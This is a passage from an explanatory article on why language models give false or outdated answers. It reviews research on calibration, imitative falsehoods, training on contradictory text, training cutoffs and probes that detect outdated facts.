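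This objection is correct but limited, and calibrated confidence can help a model decide when to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses some number of points. Guessing "Millhaven" for a Tarrow gains points on average if the penalty is below 0.901/0.099, or about nine points. Above that, the model should decline to answer, but it would have to do so for every unknown Tarrow, since it has the same confidence in its guess for each of them.

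Calibration also depends on which questions people ask. Suppose 900 of 1,000 Tarrows live in their home country, and 880 of them were born in Millhaven. Of the 100 who live abroad, only 21 were born in Millhaven. The overall share is still 90.1%. A model that relies on the surname alone is calibrated for Tarrows as a whole, but a user who asks about the emigrants will get the wrong birthplace 79% of the time.

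Something similar happens with real people. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and estimated its confidence from how well repeated answers agreed. Its confidence was close to its accuracy overall, and the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Good calibration on average can therefore hide large errors for particular groups, and Chen and colleagues call the error from such hidden differences grouping loss. Their result doesn't show that names caused the difference, because the training data may have contained less about the Indian and Chinese people in the test.

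The objection also assumes that models are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and measured confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated across sets of questions when they answered directly. Calibration was no longer reliable after developers trained the models to follow instructions, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Most people use models trained to follow instructions, so a chatbot that gives the same birthplace nine times out of ten may be right less than 90% of the time.

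It is unclear whether the associations also made the models in the SimpleQA test overconfident. Wang and colleagues show that GPT-5 was more confident when overlap was high, but they don't report how often its answers were right in each group. The extra confidence was justified on average only if accuracy rose just as much, in which case some confident errors were still to be expected.

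## What does a model learn when its training text is false or contradictory?

A model can learn a falsehood directly from false text, whereas surname rules and overshadowing can produce errors even from accurate text. In the Corvane example, training rewards the model for predicting both Daniel Osei, the real chief executive, and Paul Reyes, whom some directories wrongly list as chief executive.

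### Imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. The paper contrasted this with ordinary mistakes, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 instead of 152,643 when multiplying 1,241 by 123. GPT-3 hadn't learned multiplication well enough, and a better model would get this right. But if people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts text better may be more likely to repeat the claim.

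TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. To make the test hard, the researchers drew about half of the questions from a set that remained after they discarded any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

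Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The test counts any answer without a false statement as truthful, even "No comment", so small models got some credit for uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question.

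To check whether odd wording was the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, making it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, and rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Imitation therefore probably explains much of the trend, although the questions could also have exposed some other weakness.

The trend has since reversed. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reported that the most capable models now often scored highest on the test. Scores also seemed to rise with size among models that had only been pretrained. Chat models did much better than pretrained models of similar general ability, which suggests that training after pretraining also helps.

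*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) examined 63 pretrained models. In most model families, scores first fell as models got larger, then rose. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and some families trained on more carefully selected text showed no initial fall. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and still did badly, so size alone can't explain the reversal. Better training data probably contributed, and newer models may also have seen the questions, which have been public since 2021.

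Scores on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA need some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% without seeing the question, partly because several wrong options often paraphrased each other, so the odd one out was likely to be right. The test's creators responded with a two-option version. Nearly all models scored higher on it, and the creators took this as a sign that models hadn't relied much on the flaw. This is weak evidence, because guessing alone scores 50% with two options but at most 20% with five or six.

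### Random errors and one false rule

TruthfulQA can't show how much false text a model needs to see before it repeats a falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled the training text by writing it. The main corpus had 5,000 math problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or errors from a single false rule for each type of problem. For example, a model might see these answers to 3(2x + 5) − 4x:

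| Solution | Source of the error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 2x + 15 |
| Random error | An unpredictable slip, different in each problem | 2x + 11 |
| Coherent error | The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, used every time | 2x + 5 |

Krestnikov then measured how the models divided their probability between correct and wrong answers:

correct share = probability of the correct answer / total probability of the correct answer and every possible wrong one

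"Every possible wrong one" means every error that the program writing the corpus could have produced for that problem. Half of the solutions are correct, so a model that only matches the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. These were the results for models trained from scratch:

| Parameters | Correct share with random errors | Correct share with one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
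| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model favored correct answers over random errors. Small models also give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't show that they preferred errors. In a related test, models trained only on correct solutions scored 99.7% with 86 million parameters but 64.1% with 3.5 million. On a second corpus, where each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference for correct answers appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

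No model favored the correct answer over the single false rule. Scores were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. For solutions of equal length, scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Larger models gave similar results and were no better at rejecting a consistent falsehood. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters were correct 54.5% to 56.8% of the time when the errors were random, and 49.3% to 50.7% of the time when the errors followed one false rule.

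### Why are random errors easier to reject?

A model can learn to work out correct answers from the problems, because each correct solution it sees helps it learn how. It has to memorize random errors one by one, because they can't be worked out from the problem. But when errors follow a false rule, the model can learn that rule from many examples, just as it learns to produce correct answers.

Krestnikov first explained the results through compression, the idea that training favors the set of answers with the shorter description. Two experiments designed to confirm this explanation failed to do so. In one, the false rule used a table of between 1 and 64 numbers. Larger tables made the rule's description longer but left the calculation much the same. The correct share should have risen with table size, but in the 86-million-parameter model it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The revised paper withdraws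 the claim that longer false rules are easier to reject.

Predictability seems to matter more. In another experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten amounts was added to the correct product to make the false answer. Models could learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. This doesn't show that they preferred the false answer, because in the model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still almost twice as likely as the false answer the pattern gave. The correct share may also have fallen because the models were less sure of their arithmetic.

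Models don't always learn consistent errors as well as the truth. The false rule with a single number in its table made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct. The correct share was above 50% at every size, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

As with surnames, the average penalty is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its training text, which here means giving correct answers half of the probability. Giving them 59% raises the penalty by only about 0.02 bits per answer, so a small advantage in how easily the model learns correct solutions could be enough to produce the preference.

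### Why comparing pairs overstated the preference

Researchers often test whether a model prefers correct answers by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This can make a model look truthful when it only matches the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, about the average in Krestnikov's main test, and half the training answers are correct. A model with no preference gives 50% to the correct answer and about 4.2% to each wrong one. When the correct answer is compared with any one wrong answer, it has 92% of their combined probability.

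When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer in the corpus, it received 77.6% of the probability in the model with 86 million parameters. Its share fell to 59.0% when the comparison included the other possible wrong answers. The two-answer comparison therefore made the preference for the correct answer look about three times as large, at 27.6 points above chance instead of 9.

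But the same splitting can help users when the wrong pages disagree with each other. Suppose ten pages name Osei as Corvane's chief executive and ten others each name a different wrong person. Osei gets about half of the probability and each wrong name gets about 5%, so software that picks the most likely name answers correctly. If all ten wrong pages name Reyes, he and Osei each get about half.

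The results were similar when Krestnikov's models wrote out their own solutions. The 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those trained on one false rule solved 35.5%.

When the errors are consistent, their frequency has a large effect. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were. Pair comparisons are fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

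### How much false text changes an answer?

Krestnikov trained models from scratch, but developers often update a model that has already learned many facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 subjects. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The passages imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic writing.

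| False share of the training passages | Answers that gave the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Typically, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither alternative, and this share changed little, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. If we exclude the answers that matched neither and use the middle of each range, about 10% of the remaining answers were false when 10% of the passages were, and about 43% were false when half of the passages were. The models' answers roughly followed the mix of text. At 50%, correct answers were slightly more common than false ones, which may be due to the models' earlier training.

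The models' answers often changed in sudden jumps. With entirely false passages, they shifted clearly after about 1,000 training steps. Answers about common facts shifted more than answers about specialized ones. When Churina and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but more of their other answers were unclear instead of matching the falsehood. Scores on TruthfulQA stayed mostly stable, so a general test of truthfulness can miss damage to a model's knowledge of particular facts.

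The training text was unusually concentrated, because it contained only passages about the tested facts. Some of the "false" passages were also arguably true. For example, one tested fact was that hockey players hit a puck, and the false version replaced "puck" with "ball". But one of the passages describes a street hockey tournament, where players often use a ball.

### When the false number fades

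A model can stop repeating a false detail and still be wrong. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied a claim from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 were facing charges for deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of the posts, or neutral text. They then asked each copy how many people faced charges for deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether the reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is below 50, so a reply of 133 is wrong on both checks.

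During training on the misleading posts, replies that gave exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, while wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Someone who checked only for "183" would think the effect of the posts had almost disappeared.

| Training text | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 86 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 48 of 96 |

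Models trained on neutral text instead of the posts also often answered 133, so most of these errors would probably have happened anyway. The misleading posts added 18 wrong decisions, but the 96 decisions come from only 48 replies, each checked against both thresholds. None of the final models answered 24, even after training on the corrected posts. The researchers determined the decisions by applying their thresholds to the models' answers, so the test doesn't show how a model would act on the number.

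The evidence that the arson story lasted is stronger. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text and 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183.

Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led models to repeat that claim in 58% of responses, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave 183 but described the cases as charges never led models to make that claim. Correcting only the number would therefore not have stopped models from repeating the claim about arrests.

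### Does correcting a fact undo the damage?

Tian and Rizoiu tested this by training models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After training on 1,000 such statements per country, eight models favored the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a particular group of four cities, and used a fixed rule to choose one of eight cities based on the answers.

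Training on false statements increased choices of the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with the same amount of training on true ones. Direct questions can therefore exaggerate how far a falsehood will spread to other tasks, but they can also miss damage. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the city task fell 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while its choices of the false capital rose only 10.3 points.

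Further training on other text didn't remove the falsehoods. In one experiment with Qwen models, 121 of 165 prompts produced a false capital before further training that left out the affected countries, and 146 did afterward.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. In one experiment, models again favored the true capital in 96% to 100% of comparisons. But their accuracy on the city task was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models that received the same corrective training without the earlier false statements scored 88.4%.

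This doesn't mean that the models still stored the false capitals. They chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, and their yes-or-no answers were close to random. Together, the false training and the correction seem to have damaged their ability to answer that kind of question.

In that experiment, false statements replaced the true ones. When the training text contained both, as web text often does, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Lasting damage may therefore depend heavily on whether the true statements remain in the training text.

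### Medical claims in web corpora

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims in public training corpora. They found documents that mentioned both parts of a claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism", close together. GPT-4o then sorted a sample of the documents by whether they supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. These are four of the estimates for the Dolma corpus:

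| Claim | Supporting documents | Supporting share of documents that took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 27,000 | 30% |
| Fluoridated water increases cancer risk | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 330 | 66% |

In both OLMo and Alpaca, the share of documents supporting a claim predicted false answers better than the number of supporting documents did. The vaccine claim has about 140 times as many supporting documents as the magnet claim, but more than twice as many documents oppose it as support it. The fluoride and magnet claims had the highest shares of supporting documents across the corpora, and none of the three models with public training text denied either one. Twelve claims are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the experiments in which the balance between true and false text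 affected the answer.

The wording of the user's question also affects the answer. When Jia and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether there was evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 31% did.

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect by inserting unsupported medical claims into pretraining text. According to Jia and colleagues, the study showed that even small amounts of incorrect information can spread through a model's output.

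### How closely do these experiments resemble the web?

A popular myth resembles Krestnikov's false rule, because many pages repeat the same claim in different words. Unrelated typing errors are more like the random errors. But the modest preference for correct math may not extend to isolated facts, because a math problem contains what a model needs to work out the right answer, while Corvane's name doesn't reveal who its chief executive is.

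In one test closer to ordinary text, Krestnikov swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models favored the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. As with the math, they showed no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood.

True and false solutions in the math corpora also looked alike, whereas web pages differ in style and source, which could help a model separate reliable claims from unreliable ones. Krestnikov cites work by Li and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on conflicting information favored the more formal text. That preference could help a model reject a badly written rumor, but not a polished false article.

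Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. But they put the conflicting claims in the prompt, so their result may not apply to claims in training data.

The web also contains rebuttals, which must mention the false claim to reject it. A model could learn the rebuttal, or only that the claim's words often appear together. The medical counts suggest that opposing documents help, and the corrected bushfire posts led to fewer wrong decisions than neutral text. But each bushfire model was trained on either the misleading posts or the corrected ones, while a model trained on the web would probably see both.

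The balance of true and false text available to developers may also be changing. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files, which websites use to tell crawlers what they may collect. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share for reputable news sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

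If a crawler lost half of the reputable sites and almost no misinformation sites, the ratio of reputable to misinformation sites in its collection would fall by nearly half. Crawlers can ignore these files, though, and developers can buy articles directly from publishers. The study measured which sites gave permission, so it can't show whether actual training corpora have become less accurate.

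## Why do models give answers that used to be true?

One cause of stale answers is that a fact changed after the model's training cutoff. Suppose Daniel Osei, the chief executive of Corvane, leaves in June 2025 and Ines Calder succeeds him. If a model's training data ends in December 2024, it contains no page that calls Calder chief executive. When a user asks in 2026 who runs the company, "Osei" is the best answer the training data supports.

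Now suppose the same model answers "Marta Lindqvist", who left in 2023, before the cutoff. Because 400 pages in the training text name Osei, the model may have learned the newer answer and still give the older one. Rewording the question might be enough to make it name Osei, whereas it would need new information to name Calder.

### Twenty old documents for every new one

Suppose a chief executive holds the job for ten years, and 1,000 documents a year give her that title. Six months before the training cutoff, a successor takes over and gets coverage at the same rate. The corpus then has 10,000 documents that name her as chief executive and 500 that name him. A model that matches these frequencies gives her name a probability of 20/21, or 95.2%, and software that picks the most likely name will always pick hers. He would need ten years in the job to have as many documents as she does.

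A model that ignores dates has a loss of 4.39 bits each time the successor's name appears, and 0.28 bits on average. If a page says "in 2024" near the name, a model that uses the year can avoid most of that loss, so training favors linking each name to its period. But many pages are undated, and when a question has no date, the model may give the name it has seen more often.

Real coverage is uneven. A change of chief executive brings a burst of articles, which should make a model more likely to name the successor, although many of those articles also name the person leaving. Tong and colleagues found that unequal exposure can shift a model's preference between two names, but both names were correct answers, so they didn't test whether a model prefers an old answer to its replacement.

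### When does a model's knowledge end?

Most of a model's training text is older than its stated cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that best matches a model. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose text each model predicted best. Models trained on the Pile best matched versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019.

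Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, including years-old copies of Wikipedia articles. Deduplication also missed many copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023.

Removing duplicates can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's creators deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When the Pythia developers trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, their models best matched an older version of Wikipedia.

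Later open models show larger gaps. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on five of them. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had training data up to December 2023 but best matched articles from September 2018. The average gap was 2.71 years across 13 models, including those from Cheng and colleagues' original results.

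OLMo 2 can favor the 2018 wording of an article but still have learned enough from later text to put 2022 in the past tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues also gave the models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. On average, the year when the past tense stopped being more likely was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

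Stated cutoff dates are more accurate for some recent commercial models. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, estimated that Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge ends in February 2025. Anthropic gives the same month for the end of the model's reliable knowledge, although its training data run to July. For Gemini, the measured and stated dates were both March 2026, while OpenAI's stated dates were somewhat earlier than the measured ones. Some developers give no date, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found none for DeepSeek-V3.2.

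A model can misstate its own knowledge cutoff by years. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) measured the end of its reliable knowledge at September 2023 and lists the developer's date as July 2024. The model refused 5.9% of questions about events before the measured date and 32.2% of questions about later events, so it still tried to answer about two-thirds of the later ones.

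These dates describe a model's knowledge as a whole, so they don't show which answer it will give when it has learned both an old one and a new one.

### When a model has learned both answers

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) use the term "parametric temporal conflict" for cases where a model favors the older answer to a plain question but the newer one when the question includes a suitable date. They took 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach, and each outgoing holder had served at least 180 days.

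They compared how probable four pretrained models found the two names after a plain question ("Who is…?") and a dated one ("As of 2021, who was…?"). To exclude changes that a model had never learned, they kept only records where the dated question gave the newer name an average probability of at least about 5% per token. They also tried adding a short date before the plain question, or an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact:

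| Model | Older name ahead, all records | Records kept | Conflicts among kept records | Conflicts fixed by a date | Conflicts fixed by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

Such conflicts clearly exist, but they explain only a small part of the preference for older names. In more than 85% of the records where the older name was ahead, it stayed ahead even when the question included a date. In those cases, the model may not have learned the newer holder, or may have assigned the newer name a low probability.

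Adding the date also worked partly because of how Hossain and colleagues defined a conflict. They counted a record as a conflict only if the model had already ranked the newer name above the older one when the question included a date, so another way of giving the date was likely to work too. The weak effect of the instruction is more informative, because the instruction requests current information without giving the current date.

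The test doesn't measure how often users get stale answers. One record covers France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, but Emmanuel Macron replaced Hollande in 2017, so neither name is the right answer to "Who is the head of state of France?" The models often produced definitions instead of names when the researchers let them write freely.

Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 23.5% of head-of-state records for Llama-3.1-8B, followed by chief executives. For the three larger models, conflicts peaked among changes in 2020 and 2021. This fits the idea that the successors had appeared in some training text, but less often than their predecessors. The researchers did not count documents, however, so their evidence is indirect. The conflicts also varied greatly between models. Of the 1,287 records flagged for at least one model, only 6 were flagged for all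 four.

### Vietnam's new map

A reform in Vietnam provides a test for much newer models. On July 1, 2025, the country merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 new ones and left the other 11 unchanged. It also abolished its 696 districts and cut its wards and other local units from 10,035 to 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) contains 7,995 test items based on the official tables. Some items cover places that the reform did not change, which helps to distinguish outdated answers from general ignorance of Vietnamese geography.

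Sixty-seven models answered a smaller set of questions. The main question gave a ward's old address and asked which province the ward was in. Each ward's old province had merged into one with a different name. The question had three versions: a plain one, one with "as of" and a month after the reform, and one that mentioned the 2025 reorganization. A model counted as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned the reorganization, it gave only the new province for at least half the wards. At least 20 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, met this standard.

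When asked the plain question, 14 of the 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did so for about half. When the question included a date, six models gave the new province every time, but the rate was only 14% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The strict scoring makes some models look more out of date than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2% of its answers to the plain question, but in 70% it named the old province and then added that this had changed, which is much more useful than the old name alone.

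Mentioning the reorganization might also help a model guess. Three models that failed the knowledge test gave the new province for 19% to 43% of wards when the question mentioned the reorganization, up from none. When the question included only a date, they gave it for 1% to 8%. A correct answer to the dated question is therefore better evidence that a model had already learned the new map. Adding a date can also cause errors. When given one, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards from unchanged provinces in a neighboring province.

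A model might reasonably use the old map to answer a question that names an abolished district. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their post-reform names, without a district. For names that had also existed before the reform, a DeepSeek model still gave the old province 82% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85% to 93%. The Claude models had apparently used the old map because the old addresses suggested that the user wanted it, whereas the DeepSeek model favored that map more generally.

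Decades of text about the old provinces could explain the preference, but the researchers did not measure the training data. The experiment shows that a model can store an update without using it, but does not show why.

### Telling the model today's date

Developers often put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. Phan and Nguyen compared this with a date in the question itself, using 80 addresses that omitted the old province:

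| Date | Step-by-step reasoning | Answers that gave only the old province |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is…" in the system prompt | Off | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| "As of…" in the question | Off | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| "As of…" in the question | On | None for seven of eight models |

A tool for looking up the date helped little when reasoning was off. Five of six models never used it unless told to. Even when the conversation already contained the tool's result, 69% to 99% of answers gave only the old province.

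Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split in smaller models. Changing the date in the system prompt changed the year a model gave for "now" in 94.6% of tests, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. So a model may repeat the right date without applying it elsewhere. This is only a possible explanation, though, because choosing a verb tense is different from knowing facts about provinces.

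Phan and Nguyen planned the date-placement tests after seeing their main results and ran each condition once. Repeats of a related test varied by up to 10 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the largest differences in the table, but small differences between models may not be reliable.

### Facts that changed after the cutoff

Adding a date to a question can't supply an answer that is missing from the model's training data. At most, the model could warn that its answer may be out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for internal signs of outdated answers in six chat models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts for which Wikidata lists answers with dates, such as who coached a team or owned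 a company. Each question was about a particular year from 2010 to 2026.

They compared each answer with the fact's history and defined five main categories. These examples come from Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022:

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Who chaired the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
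| Anachronism | No | Who owned Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

An obsolete-current answer names the person who held a post at the training cutoff but has since been replaced. If Calder took over Corvane from Osei after the cutoff, "Osei" would be an obsolete-current answer. "Lindqvist" would be stale recall in that case, because she had left before the cutoff. If Osei were still in charge, "Lindqvist" would instead be an anachronism.

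The six small models seem to have made up answers more often than they gave outdated ones. Of their answers about changed facts, 850 fell into the stale-recall and obsolete-current categories, while 2,139 matched nobody in the records, though some of those may name real people missing from the database.

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe on each model's internal activations at the start of its answer to predict whether the fact had changed since the cutoff. They trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the year alone would often reveal whether the fact had changed.

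The probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Only the probe was trained on examples of changed facts, which gave it an advantage, but the comparison still shows that the other signals carry little information about whether a fact has changed. About 31% of stale-recall answers had higher confidence than the model's median correct answer.

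The model's activations also differ depending on whether a wrong answer names a real former holder (stale recall) or gives a name that matches no holder (confabulation). A second probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

### What could the probe be reading?

A model can learn how likely an event was from text written before it, but not whether it happened. Football clubs often replace their coaches, and governors have fixed terms. Tom Wolf's last term as governor of Pennsylvania, for example, was due to end four months after Llama 2's cutoff. A model that had learned such patterns could estimate whether an answer was still current if it also had some sense of when its training text ended, and the verb-tense results suggest that models do.

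The probe might therefore read volatility, meaning how often an answer tends to change. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues built a comparison score from the fact's history alone:

score = 1 − exp(−ht)

Here h is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years from the cutoff to the year in the question. If a club changed its coach four times in eight years, h is 0.5, and a question about who the coach was two years after the cutoff has a score of 0.63. If a company changed owners once in 20 years, a question about who owned it two years after the cutoff has a score of 0.10.

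This formula uses nothing from inside the model and had an AUROC of 0.709, higher than every confidence method but lower than the probe's 0.905 on the same questions. On the 8% of questions about facts that had not changed before, the formula gives every question the same score and so can't rank them, while the probe still had an AUROC of 0.777. The probe therefore uses more information than a fact's past rate of change.

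The probe could still be reading a forecast that is better than the formula's. The formula leaves out fixed terms, a holder's age, reports that a coach is about to lose his job, and the type of post. A coach with no earlier changes on record is still more likely to be replaced soon than a company's owner, and a model could have learned that. The probe also worked better on facts whose holders often appeared near dates in the Dolma corpus, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the top quarter and 0.782 for the bottom quarter. More dated text would help a model forecast changes.

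Elbadry and colleagues' strongest evidence that the signal depends on the particular model comes from pairs of models with different cutoffs. They gave both models the same question about a fact that had changed between the two cutoffs, and scored each with its own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff scored higher in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, which rules out a signal that depends only on the question's wording. However, the volatility formula would usually produce the same order, because t is larger for the model with the earlier cutoff. The test therefore can't distinguish knowledge that a fact has changed from an estimate that it is more likely to have changed because more time has passed.

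The year in the question may also have helped the probe. The paper's main definition counts a fact as changed if its holder at the cutoff differs from its holder in April 2026. But the labeling procedure in the appendix checks whether the holder *in the year asked about* took over after the cutoff, which is more likely for later years.

Another possibility is that the training data included some text from after the stated cutoff, so the model had seen signs of the change. Researchers could test this with officeholders who died suddenly soon after the cutoff, since their deaths couldn't have been predicted from earlier text. If the probe flagged their positions more often than similar ones whose holders survived, it would probably be detecting later text. Without such a test, the simplest explanation seems to be that the model learned to forecast such changes.

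### Choosing which answers to check

A forecast can be useful even if the model knows nothing about the actual change. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers against the database, and measured how many of the changed facts each method would catch:

| Method for choosing answers to check | Changed facts caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between repeated answers) | 24% |
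| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| First-token entropy (uncertainty about the first token) | 45% |
| Volatility formula | 49% |
| Probe for changed facts | 63% |

The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. With the probe, 76.5% of final answers were correct, compared with 73.0% for first-token entropy and 71.7% for random choice. Matching the probe's accuracy using first-token entropy required checking 29% of answers. The experiment replaced every checked answer with the correct one. A real search system would probably improve accuracy less, because it can fail to find the answer or return an outdated page.

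First-token entropy did surprisingly well here, although it had barely beaten chance at detecting changed facts. In a separate test that counted only wrong answers naming someone who had once been the correct answer, the probe detected 66% of the errors and the best other method detected 34%.

The probe would help little if a model named Lindqvist while Osei was still chief executive, because nothing would have changed since the cutoff. In all six models, its average score for anachronisms was negative, meaning "no change". Hossain and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect conflicts between old and new answers that a model had already learned. For organizations and countries that were not in its training data, this probe's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66.

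## Where does the wrong association arise inside the model?

A probe can show that an error is likely, but not what caused it. To find out why a model names Hanna Voss as Corvane's chief executive, researchers can change a word in the question or a signal inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

### Words that trigger a wrong answer

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong answers to triggers. A trigger is a set of words in the prompt that makes a particular answer more likely. The words have to appear in a certain order but don't have to be next to each other.

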